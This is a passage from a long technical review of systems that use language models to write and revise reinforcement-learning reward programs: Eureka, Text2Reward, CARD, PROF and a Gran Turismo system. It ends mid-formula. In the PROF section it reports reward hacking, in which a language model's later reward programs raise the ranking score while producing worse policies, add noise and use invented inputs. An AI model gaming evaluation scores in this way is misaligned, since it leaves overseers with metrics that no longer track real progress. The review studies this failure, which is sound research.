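# Revising LLM-written reward functions from diagnostic feedback without full retraining

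## How reward programs are written and revised, and what each revision costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Designers specify what the agent should do by writing the reward function, which computes the reward at each step, and they find it hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards are sub-optimal.

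Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of the work of writing and revising reward functions. The language model writes the reward function as a short program, a learning algorithm trains an agent with it, an evaluator judges the agent's behaviour, and the language model rewrites the program in response. The evaluator may be a test built into the environment, a person or another model. This loop often produces good reward functions, but each new program normally requires a new training run, which is the step that uses the most computation. Several later systems try to diagnose faulty reward programs with less computation. Nearly all the evidence on these systems comes from simulated robots, games and grid worlds.

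### Policies, returns and scores

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network. One attempt at the task yields a trajectory, the record of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. Policy training searches for the policy with the highest expected return under one reward function. Most of the systems use PPO, an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which improves the policy over many updates and removes the incentive for any one update to change an action's probability by more than a small fraction. PPO raises whatever return the reward function defines,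 with no check on whether the reward is sensible.

Experimenters evaluate the trained policy separately, using a benchmark score based on success flags. Many environments contain a success flag, a yes-or-no signal of whether the agent completed the task. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, the score is the fraction of test attempts in which the success flag comes on at least once, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). Meta-World also includes a hand-designed reference reward, with terms for reaching, grasping and placing, that experimenters withhold from the language model.

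A reward program is usually a weighted sum of named components. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, give a hand-written example for a four-legged robot that has to run straight ahead:

$$R = 1.5\,v_x + 0.2\,b - 0.25\,|y| - 0.1\,|\omega|$$

The robot earns reward for forward speed $v_x$ and for staying upright ($b$ is 1 while its body is at least half a metre off the ground, and 0 otherwise). It loses reward for drifting sideways by $y$ and for turning at rate $\omega$. It succeeds at the task only if, after 0.8 seconds of acceleration, it holds at least 2 metres per second until the fifth second, drifts no more than 2 metres, and never falls. A robot that runs at 1.9 metres per second fails this test just as one that falls over immediately does, but the weighted sum gives the running robot more reward at every step.

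### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns to maximise from the fitness by which its designer judges it. Later authors write the task of choosing a reward as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible rewards, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces in environment $M$ under reward $R$, and $F$ is the benchmark score of that policy. The expectation is there because training is partly random, and two runs under one reward can end in different policies.

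Using $F$ directly as the reward often fails when $F$ is a success flag, because an untrained robot hand almost never completes the task by accident. Nearly every trajectory earns zero, so the learner has nothing to learn from. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) also points out that many reward functions share the same optimal behaviour, but some lead to faster learning than others. The paper looks for rewards that make the best action easy to tell from the rest and let the agent choose well without looking far ahead. It finds that these rewards speed up learning in environments small enough for the learner to store a value for every state and action. When training stops after a fixed number of steps, a reward that speeds up learning can produce a better policy than one that describes the goal more exactly.

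The best reward program depends on the learner, so a different one may perform best if the algorithm or training budget changes. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by listing the number of training iterations and the initial conditions among the learner's inputs.

Computing $F$ for one candidate reward requires running policy training to the end, because $F$ depends on the outcome of learning. $F$ also provides no derivative to show which weight to change. Singh and colleagues could search exhaustively because their candidates were small tables of values over features such as whether a simulated animal was hungry or thirsty. Exhaustive search is impossible when the candidates are free-form programs.

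### Eureka

Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, set the pattern for much of the later work. It used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. One search runs as follows.

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the environment's source code that defines the observable variables, without any existing reward. It must return a program that outputs the total reward and, separately, the value of each component.
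2. It writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Some may crash, but in every environment tested at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains one policy under each candidate that runs.
4. The task's own score ranks the policies, and the search keeps the best candidate.
5. GPT-4 receives that candidate with a summary of its training run and writes 16 new versions. The loop makes five rounds.

The prompt keeps only the latest winning reward and its summary. The search runs five times per environment, each time from a fresh start. The final reward then gets five more PPO runs, because a candidate that wins on a single run may have won by chance.

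Eureka's rewards beat the expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Engineers had tuned the PPO settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka could query the true task score for every candidate, which is an ideal evaluator for reward design. Its best programs were often unlike the human ones. For a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, one Eureka reward correlated at −0.26 with the human reward over the same training data and still produced a policy that scored better on the task.

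#### Reading the component statistics

The summary of the training run, which the paper calls reward reflection, is Eureka's diagnostic signal: the information about a program's faults that the language model gets for its next revision. The task score alone is a poor one. It shows that a policy failed and gives no clue about which term was to blame. Reward reflection therefore lists every component's value at ten or so points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum, next to the task score and the length of the episodes. The prompt adds three rules for reading the list:

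- If success stays near zero throughout, rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a component's values hardly change during training, the learner cannot optimise that component as written. Change its scale, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is far larger than the others, rescale it.

The paper's example of near-zero success starts with a human-written reward for a task in which two robot hands pour from a kettle into a bucket. In the run shown to GPT-4, success was 0.00 at all ten checkpoints. In the reported evaluation, the human reward reached 11% success, and the best program after one revision reached 91%.

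The other two rules both apply to a simulated humanoid that should run as fast as possible. Its reward had two components, the exponential of forward speed and the exponential of torso height. These are some of the readings that Ma and colleagues print:

| | First checkpoint | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
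| Task score | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 128.38 | 136.41 |

According to GPT-4's reply, the posture values were almost constant. The revision divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for energetic movements. The best task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The explanation that came with the edit is less convincing than the result. Dividing the height by 10 makes the posture component smaller and flatter, although the edit was meant to fix a component that was too flat. The edit did change the balance between the components. At the speeds already reached, the speed component falls from about 200 to about 3, so it no longer overwhelms the posture component. The rule also treats all flat components alike, whether the learner is unable to improve them or the robot already satisfies them. A humanoid whose torso stays at the same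 height from the first checkpoint on could be an example of the second case.

In a second printed example, with the robot hand, GPT-4 proposed a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the formula it wrote penalizes speeds just above the limit most and speeds well beyond it hardly at all. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each score comes from one training run, and the revised program is the best of a batch, so chance and selection may account for part of the gain. A sensible verbal diagnosis does not guarantee that the code carries it out. Eureka relies on training to catch such mismatches, and may miss some.

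The statistics help on average. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the task score alone, the average normalised score across nine tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on robots with many joints. Two rounds of Eureka also did better than a single round of 32 candidates, which generates the same number of programs without any feedback, so the gain does not come just from drawing more samples.

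### Two early variants

Two other 2023 systems used much the same loop with different diagnostic signals. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the feedback comes from a person. GPT-4 writes a reward program from an instruction, and error messages go back to it until the code runs. After each round of policy training, the user watches videos of the robot and comments in ordinary language, without needing to read the code. One instruction was to make the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down. The resulting policy made it lie upside down, which the instruction had not ruled out. The comment "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up" led to a new reward and a policy that made the robot lie the right way up. A success flag for "lying down" would have missed this error unless its author had anticipated it.

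On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt for the first program included an example reward from a related task. Without an example, the first programs were worse and the comments helped less. Ma and colleagues report nearly the opposite. When they started Eureka from human-written rewards, it improved on both good and bad ones, and they conclude that its ability to improve a reward is largely independent of where it starts. The two findings are compatible if the search matters more than the comments. Eureka draws 16 revisions per round and measures each, so a weak start does it little harm, while a person who comments on one program at a time depends on the next attempt being good. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, and the cube result rests on only three starting programs for each way of prompting,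 with the researchers playing the user.

Song and colleagues automated the feedback with a fixed template. GPT-4 writes a reward, PPO trains a policy on it, and the system samples 100 trajectories from that policy. The feedback prompt first rates the policy "good" or "bad", based only on whether its success rate passes 95%. It then lists training results (whether the reward converged, the average reward and episode length), behaviour measurements such as average speed along each axis, and the success rate itself. GPT-4 can revise the reward at most five times. For the running robot in the example above, the first reward gave too much weight to balance, and 10% of attempts succeeded. GPT-4 then increased the weight on speed and added a penalty for large actions, which raised success to 90%. Heavier penalties in the next revision raised it to 98%.

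The first program succeeded every time on two of the nine tasks, 10% of the time on one, and never on the other six. After refinement, success rates on all nine were between 85% and 100%. Two tasks used all five refinements without reaching the threshold. On one of these, pushing a ball into a hole, the final success rate was 93%, compared with 95% for the manual reward. The nine tasks took 33 policy trainings in total, counting one for each first program and one for each refinement, while a single Eureka search can take 80. The template needs few trainings because it tries one candidate at a time. Its evaluation is only as good as its success condition, and Song and colleagues say their automatic evaluation cannot capture the robot's gait.

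All three systems relied on GPT-4, and researchers have since changed nearly every stage of the loop, though the basic cycle of writing, training, judging and revising remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which compares published methods under equal conditions in a benchmark named BIRD, uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, to write the rewards.

### One round, and the bill for a whole search

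*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of one round of Eureka with the newer setup, on a Meta-World task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model writes eight reward programs, all of which pass the basic code checks. PPO then trains a policy under each program for one million steps. The policy trained with the best program presses the button in 89% of attempts, and the one trained with the worst never does. Eureka keeps the best program, tells the language model how its components (including reaching, pressing and centring) developed during training, and asks for a revision.

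Seven million of the eight million steps went into programs that the search then discarded. Those steps showed which program to keep, but a test that identified the same program with less compute would have saved most of them. The gap between the best and worst programs depends partly on the learner, however. The experimenters deliberately chose a modest PPO setup because a stronger algorithm solves several of these tasks under almost any reasonable reward. With such an algorithm, both a careful choice of reward and a good test would matter less.

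For a full search the arithmetic is short:

$$8 \text{ candidates} \times 5 \text{ rounds} = 40 \text{ trainings}, \qquad 40 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 40 \text{ million steps}$$

Eureka originally used twice as many candidates per round, with 16 in each of five rounds, so one search took up to 80 training runs. Running five searches per environment raised the total to as many as 400. Ma and colleagues report that one search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, partly because the simulator runs many copies of the environment in parallel.

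The computing time for 40 training runs depends on the robot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that 93 searches on simulated humanoids took about 2,200 GPU-hours on H200s, or roughly 24 per search. Searches on a set of assistive-care tasks needed 20 million steps per training run, or 800 million per search, but took only about 7.5 GPU-hours each because the simulation ran on the GPU. Step counts are therefore a fair way to compare methods in the same environment, but they are a poor guide to computing time across environments. These figures also assume one training run per candidate reward. Confirming that a reward was better, rather than lucky, would require repeated runs and multiply the computing time.

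There are three ways to bring it down.

A screening check uses existing information to reject some candidate rewards before training. CARD, for instance, checks whether a revised reward gives stored successful trajectories a higher return than failed ones. Rejecting half the candidates in the example would leave 20 trainings. However, a check may reject a reward that would have trained a good policy, or pass one that ranks recorded behaviour correctly but ranks new behaviour incorrectly.

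Probe runs shorten training by training a policy only long enough to see what is wrong with the reward. Probes of 100,000 steps would cut the total from 40 million steps to 4 million, not counting any longer run for the reward finally chosen. Short runs favour rewards that bring quick early progress, which may not be the ones that perform best after full training.

**Reusing earlier policies and data.** A warm start begins training from a policy learned under an earlier reward instead of from random weights. The system can also keep old trajectories and recompute their rewards under the new program, since changing the reward does not alter the recorded states and actions. Reuse reduces the training needed but makes rewards harder to compare, because a good score may reflect the inherited policy as much as the new reward.

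## CARD and PROF: testing a revised reward on stored trajectories

CARD, a system for simulated robot arms, recomputes the rewards of stored trajectories under each revised program to decide which revisions to use for training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, require a revision to give successful trajectories more reward than failed ones. If a revision meets this requirement, CARD trains a policy with it. Otherwise, CARD returns the revision to the language model with a description of how it ranked the trajectories.

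PROF, a later system from some of the same researchers, works only from recorded data, without a simulator, so throughout the search it has to test reward functions by ranking stored trajectories instead of by training.

### One cycle of CARD

CARD has two parts, the Coder and the Evaluator. The Coder uses GPT-4 to write the reward program. Its prompt gives the task, a template for the answer, and a description of the environment as commented Python classes, such as a robot class with a gripper position. As in Eureka, the program must return the value of each reward component as well as the total.

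Before any training, the Coder runs the new program briefly to catch crashes. If the program crashes, the Coder discards it and asks for a single replacement. Unlike Text2Reward, it does not send the error message back to the model. Sun and colleagues avoided this because a model asked to fix an error may change the reward's logic to get rid of it.

The Evaluator is ordinary software that collects statistics and trajectories and turns them into text, without ever calling a language model. The environment's success flag, not the Evaluator, determines what counts as good behaviour. One search runs as follows.

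1. The Coder writes a first reward program, and CARD trains a policy under it. No test is possible yet, because there are no stored trajectories.
2. The Evaluator stores trajectories and reports on the training run. The Coder revises the program in response.
3. The Evaluator recomputes the rewards of the stored trajectories under the revised program and tests whether successes come out ahead of failures.
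4. If the revision passes, CARD trains a new policy, stores the new trajectories and reports on the run as before. If it fails, CARD skips the training and reports on the ranking instead.

The language model is given the whole conversation, including earlier programs and the feedback on them, so that it can detect when a revision has made things worse. CARD revises one program repeatedly, with no other candidates to fall back on if a revision goes wrong, so it depends more than Eureka does on the quality of each piece of feedback.

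### Process, trajectory and preference feedback

After a training run, the Coder receives two kinds of feedback. Process feedback is similar to Eureka's reward reflection. It lists reward component values over training, along with the success rate, average return and average attempt length.

Trajectory feedback describes individual attempts. The Evaluator runs the trained policy and selects the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns. For each one, it prints the return, the success flag, and a sample of the rewards, component values and observations from along the trajectory. A robot arm moves very little from one step to the next, so the experimenters tune the interval between samples. This record can reveal faults that don't show up in averages. For example, if the attempt with the highest return is flagged as failed and most of its reward came from holding the gripper near the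 object, the program is rewarding the robot too much for hovering.

When a revision fails the test on stored trajectories, preference feedback replaces both. It gives the percentage of comparisons between successes and failures that the revision ordered correctly, and includes two trajectories in the same format. Since no policy has been trained with the revision, the feedback shows the Coder how the new program scores old behaviour, but not how a policy would learn under it.

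### The test on stored trajectories

Sun and colleagues call the test Trajectory Preference Evaluation. Its preferences come free with the data, since an attempt that reached the goal is better than one that did not. Let $\mathcal{T}^+$ be the stored successful trajectories and $\mathcal{T}^-$ the failed ones. A reward program $r$ is order-preserving if

$$\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^+} \bar{R}(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^-} \bar{R}(\tau), \qquad \bar{R}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

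where $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in the trajectory. In words, the worst-paid success must earn more per step than the best-paid failure.

Total reward is divided by trajectory length because many environments end an attempt as soon as the robot completes the task. Successful trajectories are therefore short, while failed ones run until the time limit. A failed trajectory can accumulate more total reward just by lasting longer, even if the reward program gives it little reward at each step.

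In practice CARD uses a looser rule than the definition. It counts how often a success earns more per step than a failure, and accepts the program if this share exceeds a threshold of 0.8. Here is an invented case with four stored trajectories, leaving out discounting to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Trajectory | Outcome | Steps | Average reward per step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 20 | 0.90 | 18 |
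| B | Success | 30 | 0.55 | 16.5 |
| C | Failure | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| D | Failure | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |

Pairing each success (A and B) with each failure (C and D) gives four pairs. Per step, A earns more than both C and D, while B earns more than D but less than C. Three of the four pairs are in order, which gives 0.75. The program fails, and CARD skips the training run. With total rewards, no pair would have been in order, because C's 60 and D's 20 both exceed A's 18 and B's 16.5.

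The pseudocode for CARD calls the test as a single step and does not specify how to count pairs. The accompanying text describes a count of successful trajectories whose average is greater than that of failed ones. The natural reading is to compare every success with every failure, as above. A stricter reading would count a success only if its average is greater than that of every failure. A would then count and B would not, for a score of 0.5. The example fails under both readings, but the stricter one would reject more programs in general.

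When applied to pairs, the rule allows many errors. CARD's listed settings include 100 trajectories. If half of them were successes, there would be 2,500 success-failure pairs, and a program could misorder almost 500 of them and still pass. Nine failed attempts could each earn more per step than any of the 50 successes, and the share of correctly ordered pairs would still be 0.82. Sun and colleagues chose a threshold over the strict definition to leave room for further changes to the reward.

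The formula also behaves oddly because it both discounts rewards and divides by trajectory length. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common value, a 20-step trajectory averages about 0.91 and a 100-step trajectory about 0.63, because the discount shrinks later rewards and the longer trajectory has more of them. If all the successes are short and all the failures long, this useless program is order-preserving. Without the discount, the two averages would be equal and the program would fail. A program that gives −1 per step would also fail, although its total rewards (−20 and −100) favor the quick success and would encourage the robot to finish sooner. Such extreme cases may be rare, since reward programs for robot arms usually contain distances and bonuses that vary along the trajectory, but the length correction does affect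 which programs pass.

### Where the labels come from

As Sun and colleagues say, CARD's test needs no ground-truth reward, but it does need the success flag to divide the stored trajectories into successes and failures. The success rate in the process feedback comes from the same flag. The experimenters also judge the final policy by its success rate, so CARD's check has the advantage of using an evaluator that agrees with the benchmark by construction.

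In other environments, someone would have to write the flag or label the trajectories. If the flag wrongly marked failed attempts as successes, the check would favour rewards that rank those attempts highly.

The test also needs at least one successful and one failed trajectory, so it can't be used if the first policy never completes the task. This could happen often if first drafts of the reward are as poor as those that Song and colleagues tested, most of which never succeeded. CARD has the least information for screening revised rewards on hard tasks, where a training run is most likely to be wasted.

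### CARD's results and the trainings it saves

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on six Meta-World tasks and six from ManiSkill2, another collection of simulated manipulation tasks. They used GPT-4, two revisions per search and five random seeds. They compared CARD with Eureka, Text2Reward, rewards written by human experts, and L2R, an earlier system in which the language model combines reward components defined by people. CARD matched or beat the automatic methods on all twelve tasks. It did about as well as the expert-written rewards or better on ten tasks, including three where it surpassed them.

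CARD used about 14,000 tokens and Eureka about 663,000, or 47 times as many. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers bill by them.) Most of that saving comes from requesting fewer programs, not from the test on stored trajectories. Eureka requests 80 programs per search, while CARD requests three, one at the start and one for each of two revisions, plus replacements for any that crash.

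The same goes for policy training. Without any test, CARD would train three policies: one under the first draft and one under each of the two revisions. It must train the first policy regardless, because the test has no data before then. The test can therefore let CARD skip at most two of the three trainings. CARD skips both only if both revisions fail the test, which leaves it with only the policy trained under the first draft. If the search is to end with a policy trained under the last revision, CARD can skip at most one training.

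By the same count, preference feedback can influence at most one program in a standard search. If the first revision fails, the Coder uses the feedback to write the second, which is the last. So the drop from Eureka's 80 trainings to CARD's three or fewer is mainly evidence that a short series of well-informed revisions can do well on these tasks. It is hard to tell from the overall scores how much the screening check contributes. The check would matter more in a longer search, or in one that generated many candidates and had to choose which to train.

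However, when Sun and colleagues allowed a third revision, performance declined instead of improving further. More feedback of the same kind may not give the language model anything new to fix, and each rewrite could damage a program that already works.

The researchers credit the gains to alternating between the three kinds of feedback. Their ablation, which removes parts of the system to see what they contribute, covers three of the twelve tasks, so it is weak support for a general claim about the mix. They also trace the reward program for one Meta-World task, unlocking a door, through its revisions. This example illustrates how the code changes in response to feedback, but not how often the check stops a program that would have trained well. Measuring that would require training the rejected programs too and comparing the policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has since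 rerun CARD beside other published methods under equal conditions.

### PROF: rewards for logged data

CARD can always fall back on the simulator, but *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, November 2025) addresses the case in which nobody can run the robot. The system has a log of past behaviour of unknown quality and one expert trajectory, both without rewards. It must produce a reward program that labels every logged step. An offline learning algorithm, which learns from a fixed set of records without trying actions in the environment, then trains a policy on the labelled log.

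Since the search cannot measure success rates, it needs a way to rank programs using the records alone. PROF works like this:

1. A language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) writes five reward programs from a description of the task and of the robot's observations and actions.
2. PROF scores each program by how clearly it places the expert trajectory above the others.
3. The language model compares the best-scoring program with the worst-scoring one and writes five new versions of the best.
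4. After one or two rounds of revision, PROF takes the best-scoring program from all the rounds and labels the log with it.

PROF's search considers 10 or 15 programs and trains a policy under only one of them. Sun and colleagues report that scoring a program takes a few minutes, while training a policy takes a million learning steps. However, PROF uses more language-model tokens than CARD. It uses a total of about 88,000 with one round of revision on the locomotion tasks and about 241,000 with two rounds on the robot-hand tasks, compared with 14,000 for CARD.

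#### The ranking rule

PROF's score assumes that the expert's return should be at least as high as that of any logged trajectory, and higher than that of a copy of the expert trajectory with random noise added. The second assumption lets PROF use noisy copies as slightly worse examples that nobody has to record. PROF makes 10,000 of these copies once and reuses them for every program. The noise added to each observation and action has a standard deviation equal to 5% of that quantity's standard deviation over the trajectory. PROF leaves the last step unchanged because noise there could turn a success into a failure or the reverse.

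Let $R_e$ be the expert's return under the program being scored. PROF first sets a threshold $\lambda$ slightly above it:

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} (1+\delta)\,R_e & \text{if } R_e \ge 0 \\ (1-\delta)\,R_e & \text{if } R_e < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

The margin allows for other logged attempts that are about as good as the expert's. The dominance score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau_i^{\text{log}}) \le \lambda\big] + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau_h^{\text{noisy}}) < \lambda\big]\right)$$

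where $N$ is the number of logged trajectories, $H$ the number of noisy copies, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program gives the expert a return of 200, so that $\lambda$ is 202. If 95% of the logged trajectories score 202 or less and 99% of the noisy copies score below 202, the dominance score is 0.97.

Unlike CARD, PROF compares total returns without dividing them by trajectory length. Noisy copies are as long as the original, so this doesn't affect the half of the score that uses them. In two of the three locomotion environments, a fall ends the attempt, so longer trajectories tend to be better and total return is a reasonable measure.

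Because of the margin, the noise half counts a noisy copy as worse even if it receives the same reward as the expert, or up to 1% more. A program that gives a reward of 1 at every step therefore gets a perfect score against the noisy copies, and also against the log if no logged attempt is more than 1% longer than the expert's. Its dominance score is then 1, even though it would not teach a robot to run. A language model with a sensible task description is unlikely to write such a program, and the ranking relies on this because its own rules would not exclude it.

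#### Revising by comparison

For the revision step, PROF uses TextGrad, a method that imitates neural network training in words. Training a network means computing an error, finding which direction to move each parameter to reduce it, and updating the parameters. In TextGrad, the language model writes a critique in place of the error, turns it into suggestions, and applies them to the text. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

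PROF starts its critique from the programs with the highest and lowest dominance scores. The language model receives the task description and the two programs, labeled "chosen" and "rejected", and has to explain the labels. The prompt omits the scores and the trajectories that each program misplaced. Sun and colleagues prefer this comparison to raw scores because they consider it more stable when scores are noisy.

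This gives the language model much less information than CARD's Coder has. CARD's preference feedback includes two trajectories broken down by reward component, so the model can look for the term that gave the failed trajectory too much reward. PROF's model is told which program ranked higher and has to infer the reason from the code. It may well credit the result to a feature that had no influence on the ranking and then strengthen that feature.

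### How well PROF's rewards train

The experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot behaviour, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. Nine datasets cover simulated robots that run, hop or walk, six cover a four-legged robot in a maze, and eight cover a robot hand that handles a pen, a door, a ball or a hammer. The researchers removed the reference rewards from the data before the search. The main experiments use IQL (implicit Q-learning) as the offline algorithm.

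The main competitor, SEABO, uses no language model. It rewards a logged step according to its distance from the nearest step in the expert trajectory. The table gives total scores over the datasets in each group. PROF's scores are for its best-ranked program before revision and after one, two and three rounds of revision.

| Datasets | Reference reward | SEABO | PROF, no revision | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
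|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 692.4 | 713.3 | 686.4 | 724.8 | 719.1 | 700.0 |
| Maze (6) | 378.0 | 400.8 | 397.8 | 405.8 | 409.4 | 404.4 |
| Robot hand (8) | 116.4 | 153.6 | 129.2 | 124.4 | 150.1 | 130.6 |

The most solid result is that rewards chosen without any training run do about as well as the reference reward, and often better. Even before revision, the best of five drafts comes close to the reference reward on locomotion and beats it in the mazes. It does better in the mazes because the reference reward there is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, while PROF's programs also reward getting closer to the goal, which gives the learner information at every step.

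The prompts also helped. Their task descriptions come from the environments' official documentation, which for the locomotion tasks outlines the reference reward in words: forward movement earns reward, and an unhealthy posture incurs a small penalty. The language model was given this outline, though the researchers withheld the formula.

PROF's lead over SEABO is less secure. Its total on the locomotion data is 11.5 points higher, but 10.8 of those points come from one dataset, medium-to-expert hopping. On the other eight datasets, the totals are nearly equal, at 616.5 for PROF and 615.8 for SEABO. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the reward scaling range for a few datasets, including the hopping one, to improve performance. On the robot hand data, SEABO's total is slightly higher.

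For the robot hand, Sun and colleagues also report an average improvement of 102.3% over the reference reward. Half of this figure comes from one dataset, where the score rose from 0.1 to 0.5 out of 100, a 400% improvement that left the policy nearly useless. Without that dataset the average is about 60%, and several of the remaining gains start from scores of only 1 to 3.

A further uncertainty, which the error bars do not cover, is how different the program might have been if the language model had been sampled again. The researchers ran the search once per dataset and then trained policies with the chosen program using five random seeds, so the error bars show only how much policy training varies under one program. On three datasets for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, programs by DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced totals of 180.7 and 177.8, compared with 179.6 for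 GPT-4o. The reference reward scored 178.3, so scores on these datasets barely differ between reasonable rewards.

### Is the expert always better?

The first of PROF's two assumptions holds almost by definition in the experiments. Sun and colleagues choose as the expert the logged trajectory with the highest return under the reference reward for the locomotion and robot-hand tasks, and one that reached the goal for the mazes. Earlier work on these datasets selected the expert in the same way, which makes the comparison with SEABO fair. But this means the search still depends on the reference reward, which is used to select the example against which PROF judges every program. A user whose log has no rewards would need a person, or some other evaluator, to find the best attempt.

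A worse choice of expert would make the score penalize good programs. Suppose the person picks an attempt that is better than 90% of the log, and the other 10% are clearly better than it. A program that ranks everything correctly then gets 0.9 on the log half and at most 0.95 overall, while a program that rewards some habit peculiar to the chosen attempt can score 1. The 1% margin protects against near ties but not against an error this large.

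Some of these "expert" trajectories also fall well short of expert performance. On a scale where 100 is expert level, the best half-cheetah trajectory scores 45.0 in the medium-quality dataset and 42.4 in the replay dataset. Policies trained on PROF's rewards with a second offline algorithm, TD3+BC, outperformed these supposedly superior examples, scoring 54.3 and 46.2. They also scored 94.8 on a third dataset, where the best logged trajectory scored 92.8. Policies trained on the reference reward also beat the best trajectories, but by smaller margins.

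A policy can outscore the expert without contradicting the ranking rule, which compares the expert only with the log and with noisy copies. The expert is not an upper limit on good behaviour, so a useful reward must score a 54-point policy above the 45-point example. The dominance score cannot test this because the data contain no trajectory that good. The reward programs do it because the language model wrote them to reward speed in general. SEABO rewards staying close to the example, which makes it less able to do this, and with TD3+BC it reached only 45.9 on the medium-quality dataset.

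### Higher scores, worse policies

PROF keeps every program it generates and selects the one with the highest dominance score, so the selected program's score never falls from one round to the next. Yet the third round produced worse policies than the second in all three groups of datasets.

Sun and colleagues print the reward programs for three of the datasets. The third-round program for the two-legged walker penalised changes in the torso's height and angle, which the researchers regard as unrelated to the task. They call this reward hacking because it raised the dominance score without helping the robot. The language model also invented two inputs, a goal position and the previous action, that the environment never supplies. Both default to an empty value, so the terms that use them never run.

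In one maze, the third-round program added random noise to its reward for moving forward. Its dominance score was higher than its predecessor's, but the policy's score fell from 75.8 to 71.0. That drop is within the spread between seeds, so the noise may not have done much harm, but a ranking that places such a program higher no longer measures progress on the task.

Even the walker's best program, from the first round of revision, contains mistakes that the ranking did not detect. A comment in the code describes its progress bonus as the change in the robot's position, but the bonus uses the change in the robot's speed, so it rewards acceleration. The program also penalises any torso height above 1.0 metres because the task description in the prompt gives 0.8 to 1.0 as the permitted range, but the upper limit in the environment's code is 2.0.

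The policy still scored 82.4, compared with 73.8 under the reference reward, because the reward for forward speed is large enough to outweigh both errors. The acceleration bonus nearly cancels out over a whole trajectory, since its sum depends only on the difference between the final and initial speeds. Errors of this kind have little effect on how complete trajectories are ranked, so nothing in the feedback would lead the language model to correct them. They are harmless as long as they remain small relative to the main term.

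Someone using PROF as intended would also have to decide when to stop revising. Sun and colleagues recommend one round for simple tasks and two for complex ones, and their main results follow this rule. These numbers of rounds gave the best totals when they tested the finished policies in the simulator. Someone who had only the log and chose by dominance score would have picked the third-round programs.

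## Gran Turismo: filtering rewards by their agreement with earlier preferences

CARD sorts its stored trajectories with a success flag, and PROF relies on one expert trajectory. A goal such as winning a car race with good sportsmanship has no success flag, because nobody has a formula for sportsmanship. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for such goals. (Michel Ma, the lead author, is not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.) The system trains agents for Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, and tests new reward programs against stored preferences between earlier agents. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, helps produce those preferences.

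The test relies on a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient, which other researchers had developed to help people choose reward functions.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the coefficient to measure how far a reward function agrees with a person about which behaviour is better. The calculation starts with pairs of trajectories that the person has compared. The reward function gives each trajectory a return, and the trajectory with the higher return counts as the one it prefers. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, then compares the two sets of preferences:

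$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

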